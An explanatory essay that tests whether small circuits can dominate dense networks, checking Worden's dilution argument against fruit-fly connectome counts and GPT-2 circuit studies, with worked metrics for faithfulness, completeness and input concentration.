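# Do small dominant circuits exist in dense networks? Evidence from the fly connectome and from transformers

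## What a circuit explanation assumes

In both neuroscience and the study of artificial neural networks, a circuit is a small set of units and links that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour of a much larger network. Circuit diagrams are a standard way to explain how a fly remembers an odour or how a language model picks the next word. A neuron in a fly's brain can receive input from hundreds or thousands of other neurons, and a unit late in a language model receives the summed output of tens of thousands of units, but the diagram usually shows only two or three of these inputs. This raises the question of whether so few inputs can explain what the unit does.

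Worden (2025), in *Multi-State Neurons*, argues from counts of the fruit fly's wiring that a small circuit usually cannot dominate, because the other inputs dilute any single one too heavily. His argument is about brains. He also discusses artificial networks at some length, mostly how they learn, but compares their wiring with the fly's only briefly. He finds the diffuse connectivity and the dilution superficially similar, and little other anatomical resemblance. Using his counts to argue against circuits in AI therefore requires separate evidence.

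Whether small circuits dominate matters to people who want to check AI systems by reading their internals. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that faithful circuits may expose reasoning steps that never appear in a model's output. But if a small circuit looks sufficient only because its discoverers ignored most of the inputs, an overseer who trusts it could approve a system whose behaviour comes from somewhere else.

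### Neurons, synapses and connections

The model neuron behind nearly all these diagrams goes back to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. It is a weighted adding machine. Input number i has an activity xᵢ and a weight wᵢ, and the neuron computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and fires if s passes a threshold. Artificial networks keep the sum and swap the threshold for some other simple function. A common one, the ReLU, passes positive sums through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each term is a product of a weight and an activity, so a heavily weighted input that happens to be silent contributes nothing.

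In a brain, the weights are at synapses, the junctions where one neuron releases a chemical that excites or inhibits the next. One neuron often makes many synapses onto the same partner, and *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) defines a connection as all the synapses from neuron A to neuron B. A connectome is the map of all such connections. The paper's connectome was made from electron microscope images of one adult female fruit fly and contains 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them. A neuron's in-degree is the number of different neurons that send it input. Counting only connections of five or more synapses, which screens out many false detections, Dorkenwald and colleagues found a median in-degree of 11 among neurons that lie wholly inside the brain. One giant visual neuron has 5,080 input partners.

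A connectome contains synapse counts, which probably track the w's in the equation, but not the w's themselves. *Drosophila* researchers commonly use these counts as a proxy for connection strength, as *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* does explicitly. The connectome also lacks the x's, because the images come from a dead brain.

### One arrow, 948 neurons

The fly's olfactory memory circuit is about the closest thing insect neuroscience has to a textbook diagram. *The Making of Long-Lasting Memories* gives a simplified version. An odour excites receptor neurons, which excite projection neurons, which contact the Kenyon cells of the mushroom body. Kenyon cells drive output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. Dopamine neurons that signal punishment or reward adjust this last step, so that after a bad experience the odour drives the approach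 neurons less and the fly stays away. Drawn as a diagram, the circuit has four boxes in a row and a fifth, the dopamine neurons, acting on the final arrow. Worden uses a mushroom body diagram as one of his examples, and notes that the chains in such drawings typically have two to five units.

The boxes stand for projection neurons from about 50 clusters, roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells and just 34 output neurons on each side of the brain, according to *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection*. The arrows between them stand for very different patterns of input. A Kenyon cell receives input from only 4.2 projection neurons on average, according to *A lightweight data-driven spiking neuronal network model of Drosophila olfactory nervous system*, so a single projection neuron could plausibly matter a good deal. By contrast, *A connectome of a learning and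 memory center* lists an output neuron that receives 12,770 synapses from 948 Kenyon cells, so the average Kenyon cell supplies about 13.5 of them, or around 0.1%.

That arrow is understood to stand for a population of Kenyon cells. *The cellular architecture of memory modules in Drosophila supports stochastic input integration* describes a detailed model of this type of output neuron with its 948 inputs. In simulation, odour input robustly made the neuron fire. Each input's share is tiny, but the shares add up when enough inputs are active together. This does not justify similar arrows in diagrams where a box is supposed to mean a single neuron or a small handful.

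### Inside a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers, a vector. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps for every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. If r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the stream after layer i, then

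r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the layer's attention heads write and m⁽ⁱ⁾ what its feed-forward part, the MLP, writes.

An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes how strongly the current position should draw on, or "attend" to, each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of the information at those positions, and adds a transformed version to the residual stream at the current position. An MLP neuron operates at a single position. It computes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds the result back along a fixed direction. The entries it sums are themselves sums of everything earlier components added to the stream.

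MLP neurons in different layers are not directly connected, but because the residual stream is additive, one can calculate an implied weight between any two components from how closely the direction the earlier one writes to aligns with the direction the later one reads from. Elhage and colleagues call these virtual weights. GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019) has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 MLP neurons. An MLP neuron in the last layer therefore reads a sum of contributions from all 144 heads and 33,792 earlier MLP neurons, several times the in-degree of the most connected neuron in the fly. Many of those contributions may be close to zero, and others may cancel. They also share 768 dimensions, which is one reason researchers expect networks to store several concepts in overlapping directions (superposition).

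### What researchers mean by a circuit

The term "circuit" entered AI research through work on vision. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of features and the weights that link them. A feature is a direction in a layer's activity that responds to something recognisable. The circuits they studied often had fewer than a dozen features. For example, the weights of one unit in an image classifier show that it detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their curve detectors also had "a long tail of smaller connections to other features", but judged these connections to be secondary.

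Worden disputes that judgement for brains. He writes that neuroscience diagrams are based on the assumption that the inputs shown determine what each unit does, and that the inputs left out are background noise too weak to change it.

Later work on language models shifted the definition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. Under this definition, the subgraph must perform well once the experimenter has neutralised the rest of the model, but its links need not outweigh the others.

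### The indirect object circuit

The best-known example in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, it scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56.

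They then worked backwards from the output. Their method, path patching, runs the model on the original sentence but replaces what one head sends along a chosen route with what it would have sent for a sentence about three unrelated people. If the score drops, the route matters. Three "name mover" heads attend to Mary and copy the name to the output. Four other heads make the name movers attend less to John, and they depend on heads further upstream that detect that John has already appeared. Two heads make the correct answer less likely, and the researchers could only guess why (perhaps hedging). The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

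Wang and colleagues give the circuit's size as 1.1% of the model, counting each head at each token position separately. If each head is counted once, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. They also left every MLP running, and the circuit depends on them. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task.

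### Ablation, faithfulness, completeness

Ablating a unit means replacing its activity with something uninformative and seeing what changes. The replacement can be zero, an average, or the unit's value on another input, and Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that the choice can change which circuit a search recovers. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later units depend on a head's average output as a constant. They instead used the average over sentences built on the same template with three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is which but preserves the grammar and the fact that a given slot holds a name.

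Two scores summarise such experiments. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit, C̄ for everything outside it, and m(·) for the average task score when only the part in brackets runs normally and the rest is ablated. With everything ablated the score is m(∅). In the form that Arora and colleagues use,

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

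A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Despite its name, completeness is better when it is low, because little of the behaviour then survives outside the circuit. Suppose a model scores 3.5 intact and 0.5 with everything ablated. The circuit alone scores 3.2, and the model without the circuit scores 1.4. Faithfulness is then 2.7/3.0 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.9/3.0 = 0.3. The two add up to more than 1 because the circuit and the rest of the model can both do the same part of the job.

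The indirect object circuit kept 87% of the full score, without subtracting a baseline. Wang and colleagues also set a harder test of completeness than the formula above. The isolated circuit and the full model should still score alike after any subset K of the circuit is ablated in both. When K is the whole circuit, the gap between the two scores is the numerator of the completeness formula. The gaps were small when K was a random subset or a whole class of heads. But a greedy search for subsets with large gaps found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score, so the circuit and the model respond quite differently to ablating those subsets.

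Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed this, because a cut-down version with 13 heads was about as faithful as the full circuit of 26. The test is also somewhat loose. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that the published circuit specifies particular links between heads, while the original evaluation ablated whole heads. Ablating whole heads leaves intact any link between two retained heads, even if the link is not part of the circuit.

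### Four things "a few inputs dominate" can mean

The phrase covers at least four claims, and people slide between them easily.

1. Weight: a few inputs hold most of a unit's total connection strength.
2. Signal: a few inputs supply most of what reaches the unit on a given occasion.
3. Sufficiency: a few units are enough to reproduce the behaviour when the others are ablated.
4. Necessity: the behaviour fails without those few units.

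An input's share of the total weight can differ greatly from its share of the signal when most inputs are inactive. If a unit has 1,000 inputs of equal weight, each holds 0.1% of the total, but when only ten are active, each of those supplies 10% of the signal. Kenyon cells are a natural example, since any one odour activates only a small fraction of them.

A circuit can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which two identical circuits run in parallel and either can produce the answer. GPT-2 small behaves somewhat similarly. Its three name movers contribute most to the correct answer in normal operation, yet knocking out all three lowered the score by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers had not expected this, and suspect the cause is dropout, a training method that switches off random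 parts of the network. Whether a circuit is sufficient also depends on how much of the behaviour it must reproduce. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports that in an ordinarily trained model doing this same task, 1,000 links reached 85% faithfulness, while 95% took 16,000.

Worden worries that a varying background drowns the signal, but sufficiency tests that average everything outside the circuit remove that variation. High faithfulness in such a test shows that the circuit works when the background is constant. Interventions in the otherwise intact model test dilution more directly. Wang and colleagues took the four heads that steer the name movers and replaced their output with what those heads produce when the two people swap roles. With the rest of the network running, the score went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred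 John about as strongly as it had preferred Mary. Four heads out of 144 can therefore control this behaviour while the rest of the network is active, whatever their share of the name movers' input.

The evidence for the four claims comes from different experiments. Recordings of activity give evidence about signal. Ablating everything outside the circuit tests sufficiency, as does restoring a few units in a disrupted run. Ablating or silencing the circuit's own units tests necessity. A wiring diagram gives direct evidence only about weight, which is where Worden's count starts.

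## Counting inputs and loops in the fly connectome

Worden took his counts from FlyWire, the fruit fly connectome that Dorkenwald and colleagues published in 2024. Its makers aligned microscope images that an earlier team had released to the public, and their software traced each neuron from one thin section of the brain to the next. Fly laboratories, teams at Princeton and Cambridge, and volunteers then corrected the software's mistakes by hand, which took about 33 person-years. As a check, the researchers had 826 finished neurons proofread again, and the two versions agreed almost completely (a score of 99.2% by volume).

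A separate program detected about 130 million synapses in the images. A synapse is useful for a wiring diagram only if both its sending side and its receiving side belong to traced neurons. The sending side belonged to a traced neuron 93.7% of the time, but the receiving side did only 44.7% of the time, because most receiving sides sit on fine twigs that proofreaders often left unattached. The published total is therefore 54.5 million synapses between the 139,255 neurons, or about 42% of the synapses detected.

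Dorkenwald and colleagues give three reasons for their threshold of five synapses per connection. A connection with many synapses is probably stronger, is more likely to turn up in another fly, and is less likely to be a mistake, since the program would have had to make the same error several times. The exact number is a judgement call, and a companion study of the fly's optic lobes used two. The threshold reduces the number of connections from 14.7 million to 2.6 million, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, which uses a slightly earlier version of the map. The current version has 2,700,513 connections of five or more synapses. These average about 12.6 synapses each and hold roughly 60% of all synapses, though they make up less than a fifth of all connections. Of these, 15,837 have more than 100 synapses, 27 have more than 1,000, and the strongest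 has over 2,400.

Synapse counts indicate connection strength better in flies than in mammals. Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) explain in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, an earlier map of part of the brain, that fly synapses are much more uniform in size than mammalian ones. Flies strengthen a connection by adding synapses, while vertebrates do so by making larger ones. Neither map includes the direct electrical junctions between neurons.

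### The dilution argument

Worden reproduces three published circuit diagrams, which model episodic memory, whisker signals in the rat, and smell in the insect mushroom body. He lists five assumptions that he thinks such models broadly share.

1. Each unit does something simple enough for one McCulloch–Pitts neuron, or a few in parallel.
2. Units compute by passing messages, and the type of the sending unit fixes what its messages mean.
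3. The inputs in the diagram determine what each unit does.
4. Those inputs outweigh the ones that the diagram leaves out.
5. Alternatively, the circuits in the diagram dominate, and other circuits running through the same units add too little noise to matter.

His counts are relevant to the last three. He would have preferred to test them on a mammal's brain, but researchers have mapped only small parts of one in this much detail.

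The central quantity is the dilution factor. For a given neuron and one of its inputs,

dilution factor = synapses from that input neuron ÷ synapses from all input neurons

If a neuron receives 1,000 synapses and 20 of them come from neuron A, then A's dilution factor is 2%. Worden treats A's contribution as the signal and everything else the neuron receives as noise. These are his results for the whole brain, with synapse counts that he multiplied by ten to make up for missing data:

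| Quantity | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution factor | 0.12% | 0.7% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| In-degree | 6 | 34 | 116 | 53 |
| Synapses a neuron receives | 130 | 940 | 4,190 | 1,930 |
| Synapses in one connection | 10 | 20 | 70 | 30 |

He concludes that the signal from any special input is "likely to be swamped by the noise from others". In a footnote, he allows only one exception, that the other inputs might hardly be firing, but he then wonders what those inputs are for.

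One connection in ten has a share larger than 6.5%, the 90th percentile, although Worden describes 6% as the size of the largest dilution factors and says that the ratio of signal to noise is a few percent at best. With 53 inputs per neuron, that is about five such connections per neuron on average, though neurons with few inputs will have a disproportionate number of them. The table doesn't show how large the biggest shares get.

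### Loops, and how far a signal can spread

Many circuit models rely on loops, in which a neuron's output comes back to it. Worden counted the 2-cycles (A to B and back to A) and 3-cycles (A to B to C and back to A) that run through each neuron. He also multiplied the dilution factors of the links in each loop. If the three links of a 3-cycle have dilution factors of 2%, 1% and 5%, the product is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

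| Quantity | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-cycles per neuron | 2 | 8 | 26 | 12 |
| Dilution product, 2-cycles | 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 3-cycles per neuron | 5 | 130 | 865 | 300 |
| Dilution product, 3-cycles | 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |

An average neuron lies on 300 different 3-cycles, so a modeller who draws one of them needs a reason to think it is special. A signal that goes once around a typical 3-cycle makes up less than a millionth of the neuron's input when it returns, so it is hard to see how the neuron could respond to it. Longer loops dilute the signal even more.

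In both kinds of loop, however, the mean dilution product is higher than the 90th percentile, so the top tenth of values must contribute more than half of the total. A small minority of loops are therefore far less diluted than the typical one, and a modeller who chooses a loop for good reasons may well be choosing from that minority. Worden does not examine those loops separately.

He also followed connections outward from individual neurons, reaching an average of 54 neurons after one step, 4,333 after two, 30,982 after three (nearly half of the 65,000 in his dataset), 57,671 after four and 62,696 after five. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that even when only the stronger connections are counted, 93.3% of neurons belong to one group in which every neuron can reach every other, and the shortest route between two of them averages 4.42 steps.

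These figures show how densely the brain is wired, but they don't show that activity spreads this way. In Worden's calculation, a neuron fires whenever any one of its inputs sends it a signal. If that were true, a single input would be enough to control a neuron, and dilution would not be a problem.

### Could many neurons act as one?

A defender of circuit diagrams could reply that each box stands for a group of neurons doing the same job, so that their small shares add up. Worden tested this by looking for pairs of neurons with nearly the same wiring. If neuron a makes sₐᵢ synapses onto neuron i, and neuron b makes s_bᵢ, then the similarity of their outputs is

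M = Σᵢ sₐᵢ s_bᵢ ÷ √(Σᵢ sₐᵢ² × Σᵢ s_bᵢ²)

M is 1 if the two neurons spread their synapses over the same targets in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no target in common. The same formula applied to their inputs gives N, and the overall similarity is P = M × N. Worden called two neurons parallel if P was above 0.6. If M and N are equal, each must be above about 0.77 to meet that threshold.

Out of 8,000 neurons chosen at random, about 7,500 had no parallel partner in the brain. Another 250 had one partner and 75 had two. A companion paper, *Parallel Neuron Groups in the Drosophila Brain* (Worden, 2025), describes about 20 groups of parallel neurons, totaling roughly 1,000 neurons, in which every pair is a close match. Most of these neurons are excitatory. A group usually has one major input neuron that feeds all its members, the sort of arrangement circuit diagrams suggest, but only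 a small fraction of the brain belongs to such a group.

The test rules out near-duplicates, but it should also rule out neurons that pool their effect on a shared target without having the same inputs. Hundreds of Kenyon cells in the mushroom body do this when they converge on one output neuron. Because P multiplies input similarity by target similarity, a pair with identical targets but different inputs scores close to zero.

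Sparse data would also lower the scores. Suppose two neurons have the same wiring, but the number of synapses detected in each connection varies at random around an average of two (as it would if most synapses were missing). This variation raises each neuron's similarity to itself but not its similarity to the other neuron. M and N are then both about 2/3, so P is about 0.44 and the pair fails the test. The effect is smaller for connections with more synapses, so some true twins would still pass, but it is unclear how many the test missed.

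### Neurons that switch off their own synapses

Worden's preferred solution is that neurons are more complicated than the McCulloch–Pitts model allows. He proposes that when a signal arrives at one of a neuron's "controlling" synapses, it releases a chemical messenger inside the neuron, which the cell's internal transport system carries to the cell body. Reactions there produce further messengers, which travel back out and deactivate some of the other synapses. With N kinds of messenger, a neuron could have up to 2ᴺ states, each with a different set of working synapses. Astrocytes, support cells that touch many synapses, might do something similar.

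In any one state, most of the wiring would be inactive. A neuron with about 50 mapped inputs might have only two or three active ones. Worden writes that the dilution factor would then be close to 1, although two or three equal inputs would each have a share of a half or a third. Either way, small circuits could work as their diagrams suggest, and a connectome would not show which ones were active.

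He says his proposals "are not supported by new experimental evidence" and offers them to prompt research. The mechanism would also be slow. He estimates that messengers in a mammalian neuron have to travel about 500 micrometres at up to 10 micrometres per second, which takes at least 50 seconds each way. That might be fast enough for learning or a change of task, but a quick reaction could benefit only if the neuron was already in the right state when the stimulus arrived.

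A simpler possibility is that learning has already weakened most of the synapses on the map until they hardly matter. Worden says this needs investigation but raises several objections. Permanently silent synapses seem wasteful to him, and a fixed set of working ones would lack the flexibility of his multi-state neurons. He also says that artificial networks do not become sparse when trained with Hebbian learning, in which connections change according to the activity of the neurons they join. This last objection is a weak guide to modern AI, because transformers learn by gradient descent instead. None of these objections shows that the synapses in a fly's brain have roughly equal effects, which the dilution argument depends on.

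### Checking the counts

Several of Worden's starting figures do not match the published map. He gives the fly brain about 65,000 neurons, fewer than half of FlyWire's 139,255, and does not explain the difference. He also says that only about one synapse in ten, or 12 million, has both neurons identified, while the published map has 54.5 million such synapses. Because he multiplied his counts by ten, the median connection of 20 synapses in his table had only two in his data. FlyWire's threshold of five synapses would have excluded more than half of the connections he analysed, including the median one.

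He argues that the dilution factor "is not sensitive to any data loss". This is true if the missing synapses are spread evenly, because the top and bottom of the fraction then shrink by the same proportion. If whole neurons are missing, however, the factor does change, because each remaining input gets too large a share.

Missing neurons would fit his numbers rather well. If he had lost most of the synapses at random, most of the surviving connections would probably have only one synapse each. His connections average three, not far below the 3.7 in the published map with no threshold. Removing half of the neurons at random would leave about a quarter of the 14.7 million connections, or 3.7 million, which is close to the 3.4 million or so that his figures imply. This is only an inference from the totals, and his paper does not say that neurons were missing.

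It might also explain why 15 of the 20 parallel groups in the companion paper lack left-right symmetry, which is odd because the fly's brain is otherwise very symmetrical. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that the two halves of the central brain differ by only 27 neurons out of more than 32,000.

It is easy to work out what the mean dilution factor would be on the full map. Each neuron's input shares add up to 1, so the shares of all the neurons together add up to the number of neurons. Dividing by the number of connections gives

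mean dilution factor = neurons ÷ connections = 1 ÷ mean in-degree

For Worden's data this is 1/53, or 1.9%, which agrees with his 1.8% apart from rounding. (It also means that the average would be the same whether one input dominated each neuron or all of them were equal.) The result depends heavily on which connections count:

| Data | Neurons | Connections | Mean in-degree | Mean dilution factor |
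|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worden | 65,000 | about 3.4 million | 53 | 1.8% |
| FlyWire, all connections | 127,978 | 14.7 million | about 115 | about 0.9% |
| FlyWire, five or more synapses | 127,978 | 2.6 million | about 20 | about 5% |

Applying the threshold gives nearly three times Worden's figure, and keeping every connection gives half of it. The 5% is somewhat high because it excludes the discarded synapses from the neuron's total input. If the total includes them, a connection of five or more synapses supplies roughly 3% of the input on average.

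The average input is therefore small however one counts, and Worden is right on this point. Dorkenwald and colleagues also found that neurons with more synapses mainly have more partners, with only slightly stronger connections on average. A neuron's synapse count correlates above 0.9 with its number of partners, but only 0.3 or less with its average connection strength. Each input to a large neuron therefore tends to be a smaller share of the total, which also supports Worden.

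But the mean in-degree of 20 is well above the median of 11, because a few neurons have very many inputs. A neuron with 11 equal inputs would get 9% from each. Dorkenwald and colleagues also point out that the branches of some very large neurons work as partly independent compartments. They suggest that one such neuron, which has 5,080 inputs, may be better treated as many smaller units. An input that is negligible to the whole neuron could still be important to the branch that receives it.

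### Are there more loops than chance would produce?

Worden takes the large number of loops as a sign that no particular loop matters, but he does not compare the number with a null model. As a rough comparison, if each of 65,000 neurons drew 53 inputs at random, a neuron would lie on about two 3-cycles (53³ ÷ 65,000 ≈ 2.3) and almost no 2-cycles (53² ÷ 65,000 ≈ 0.04). Worden reports averages of 300 and 12, respectively. Some of the excess must come from highly connected neurons, which lie on many loops by chance, so a fair comparison has to account for them.

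*Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* makes this comparison for connections of five or more synapses, mainly using reciprocity and the clustering coefficient. Reciprocity, the probability that neuron B connects back to neuron A if A connects to B, is 0.138 across the brain. The clustering coefficient is the probability that two partners of the same neuron are connected to each other, in either direction. It is 0.0477 in the paper's text and 0.0463 in its table of comparisons.

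The paper compares these values with those of four kinds of random network. The simplest keeps only the total number of connections. The second keeps every neuron's number of inputs and outputs but shuffles who connects to whom. The third makes connections more likely between neurons whose branches lie within 50 micrometres of each other. The fourth keeps every neuron's number of inputs and outputs, as well as the number of connections within and between the brain's 78 regions.

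| Measure | Same total | Same inputs and outputs | Distance | Inputs, outputs and regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity in the fly | 858 times higher | 43.8 times | 45.9 times | 7.22 times |
| Clustering in the fly | 144 times higher | 7.57 times | 10.9 times | 2.88 times |

The last comparison is the most demanding and accounts for much of the excess, but two-way connections are still seven times as common as expected from the brain's layout and its hubs.

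The paper also counts how often each pattern of three connected neurons occurs. The three simplest feedforward patterns are rarer than in the first two kinds of random network, and all the others are more common, including the 3-cycle. The connectome has 280,558 3-cycles, and 66,835 neurons are in at least one. Across the whole connectome, a neuron is in between six and seven on average, far below Worden's 300. The counts differ partly because of the threshold and partly because the paper counts a loop as a 3-cycle only if all three links are one-way. It counts loops that contain a two-way link under other patterns.

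Two-way connections have more synapses on average than one-way connections, and they most often pair an excitatory neuron with an inhibitory one. The three most common kinds of 3-cycle all include at least one inhibitory neuron, so they may inhibit activity indirectly. Strongly recurrent patterns are especially common in the ellipsoid body, which helps the fly keep track of its heading, while pattern frequencies in the mushroom body are close to chance. Within most single regions, 3-cycles are rarer than expected by chance.

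This is hard to reconcile with Worden's description of the brain's static wiring as diffuse and amorphous. If loops were just a by-product of dense wiring, they should not be so much more common in the fly brain than in shuffled networks. But this does not show that any one loop controls its neurons, since a common pattern can still be heavily diluted. The same paper also tested how distributed the network is by deleting neurons, starting with the best connected. The two halves of the brain stayed connected until about 60% of all neurons were gone.

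### Which connections would another fly have?

A connection that recurs across flies is more likely to be part of the brain's design than one that appears once. Schlegel and colleagues looked for such connections by comparing three half-brains: the left and right sides of FlyWire, and Scheffer and colleagues' earlier partial map of a different female. They matched neurons by cell type and pooled all the synapses between each pair of types, so their figures describe links between types. A type may contain several neurons, but 59% of the matched types have just one on each side.

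Of the links in the earlier map, 53% also appeared in FlyWire. A link with a single synapse had a 42% chance of appearing in a given half of FlyWire and a 16% chance of appearing in both. Links that had more than ten synapses, or that supplied at least 0.9% of the receiving type's input, appeared in the other half-brains over 90% of the time. The rate reached 99% for links that supplied more than 2.6% of the input, or about 31 synapses.

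Synapse counts were less stable than the existence of links. Links with 30 synapses in the earlier map averaged 29 in FlyWire, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13. Strong links can also be missing. On the right side of FlyWire, one neuron that carries signals out of the brain receives 34 synapses from one cell type, and its counterparts in the other two half-brains receive none. Some of the variation comes from imaging and detection errors, and Schlegel and colleagues advise against interpreting differences of 30% or less.

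These results give circuit researchers a reason to leave most links out of a diagram, since only about 7% of links pass the 0.9% mark. The median share in Worden's data is 0.7%, although his figure is for single neurons. So a share that looks negligible next to a neuron's total input can still be large enough to recur reliably from one fly to the next.

However, that 7% of links holds only 54% of the synapses. The other 46% belong to weaker links, many of which another fly might not have. If these links are real and active, they still excite or inhibit their targets, as the stronger ones do. Leaving them out makes the map more reliable, but it does not remove the background that worries Worden.

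## What an input's share can and cannot show

Each neuron's input shares add up to 1, so the average dilution factor is one divided by the mean in-degree. It would be about 1.9% even if every neuron in the brain got nearly all its input from one partner, so a small average is not evidence for Worden's claim that no single input can dominate a neuron.

### Why the mean cannot test dominance

Two invented neurons with 50 inputs each show what the mean misses. The "even" neuron receives 2% of its synapses from each input. The "uneven" neuron receives 40% from one input, 20% from another, and 0.83% from each of the other 48. The mean share is 2% in both. A measure that separates them is the effective number of inputs. If pᵢ is the share that comes from input i, then

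effective number = 1 ÷ Σᵢ pᵢ²

For the even neuron, the sum is 50 × 0.02² = 0.02, so the effective number is 50. For the uneven neuron, it is 0.4² + 0.2² + 48 × 0.0083² = 0.203, so the effective number is about 5.

Percentiles can also mislead. In the uneven neuron, 48 of the 50 connections each have a share of 0.83%, so the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile are all 0.83%. Those three figures make the neuron look more diluted than the even one.

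Ecologists, economists and physicists have long used the sum of squared shares to measure concentration. *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks* (Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani, 2009) uses it to detect when a few links dominate a node, and compares it with a null model in which the shares are the k pieces of a stick cut at k − 1 random points. Random cuts already make the pieces unequal, and the expected sum of squares is 2/(k + 1). A neuron with 50 inputs would therefore have an effective number of inputs (the reciprocal of the sum) of about 25 by chance. With the paper's suggested margin of two standard deviations, an effective number below about 20 indicates unusually concentrated input.

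The null model also gives the chance that a particular link to a neuron with k inputs has a share of at least p, which is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. For this chance to be below 5%, a link needs about 6% of the input to a neuron with 50 inputs, but 26% of the input to a neuron with 11. A share that is unusual in a neuron with many inputs can therefore be ordinary in one with few. Serrano and colleagues' results for US air routes show how concentrated a real network can be. The 17% of routes that passed the 5% test carried 83% of the passengers.

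### How much the strongest inputs supply

Worden does not report effective numbers, but his table gives bounds on how much of a neuron's input the strongest connections supply. The top tenth of connections, about 5.3 per neuron, have shares of at least 6.5% each, so together they supply at least 5.3 × 6.5% = 34% of the input on average. The lower percentiles imply that the other nine tenths supply at least 17%, so the top tenth supplies at most 83%.

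Neurons with few inputs inflate these figures. If a neuron has 15 equal inputs, each has a share of 6.7%, so all 15 are in the top tenth although none stands out. A tenth of the neurons in the table have six inputs or fewer. Neurons with few inputs could account for the entire top tenth only if at least 40% of all neurons had 15 inputs or fewer. That seems high when the median is 34, but the table does not rule it out. Finding out how many neurons have a dominant input would require calculating the effective number for each neuron.

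### One input against the fluctuations of the rest

Even when all inputs are equal, 2% understates how easily one of them can be detected. Variation in the other inputs obscures its signal, and that variation grows more slowly than their total as inputs are added. A large but steady total does not obscure the signal, because a higher threshold can offset it. Worden compares the size of one input with the total of the others, not with their variation.

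Ahmadian and Miller (2019), in *What is the dynamical regime of cerebral cortex?*, give the standard derivation. Suppose K inputs fire randomly and independently. Each spike raises the neuron's voltage by J, and each input sends n spikes on average during the short time over which the neuron adds up its input. For random (Poisson) firing, the variance of a spike count equals its mean, so one input contributes a variance of J²n. The variances of independent inputs add, which gives

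mean = J × K × n

standard deviation = J × √(K × n)

If the number of independent inputs goes up a hundredfold, the mean of their sum also goes up a hundredfold, but its standard deviation goes up only tenfold. For a neuron with 53 equal inputs, the other 52 together vary √52 times as much as any one input. The ratio of signal to background for one input is therefore 1/√52 = 0.14, about seven times its 0.02 share of the total. If ten inputs fire together, their contributions add directly while the other 43 still partly cancel, and the ratio is 10/√43 = 1.5. When the shares are unequal, the ratio is the signal's share divided by the square root of the sum of the others' squared shares.

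| Signal | Share of input | Signal ÷ background |
|---|---|---|
| One of 53 equal inputs | 1.9% | 0.14 |
| One input with 6.5%, 52 others equal | 6.5% | 0.5 |
| Ten of 53 equal inputs, firing together | 19% | 1.5 |
| The uneven neuron's strongest input | 40% | 1.9 |
| The uneven neuron's two strongest inputs, firing together | 60% | 10 |

A ratio of 0.14 is still weak. It means that one input accounts for 1/53 of the variance in the neuron's total input, so the 2% figure does hold for variance. The neuron could raise the ratio to 1 by averaging over 52 independent periods while the signal stayed constant, but that would be too slow for many purposes.

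The calculation also assumes that the background inputs are independent. If every pair of them has a correlation of just 0.1, the background from 52 inputs is two and a half times as large, and one input's ratio falls from 0.14 to 0.06. The ratio for the ten inputs that fire together falls from 1.5 to 0.7, so their combined effect is now smaller than the background.

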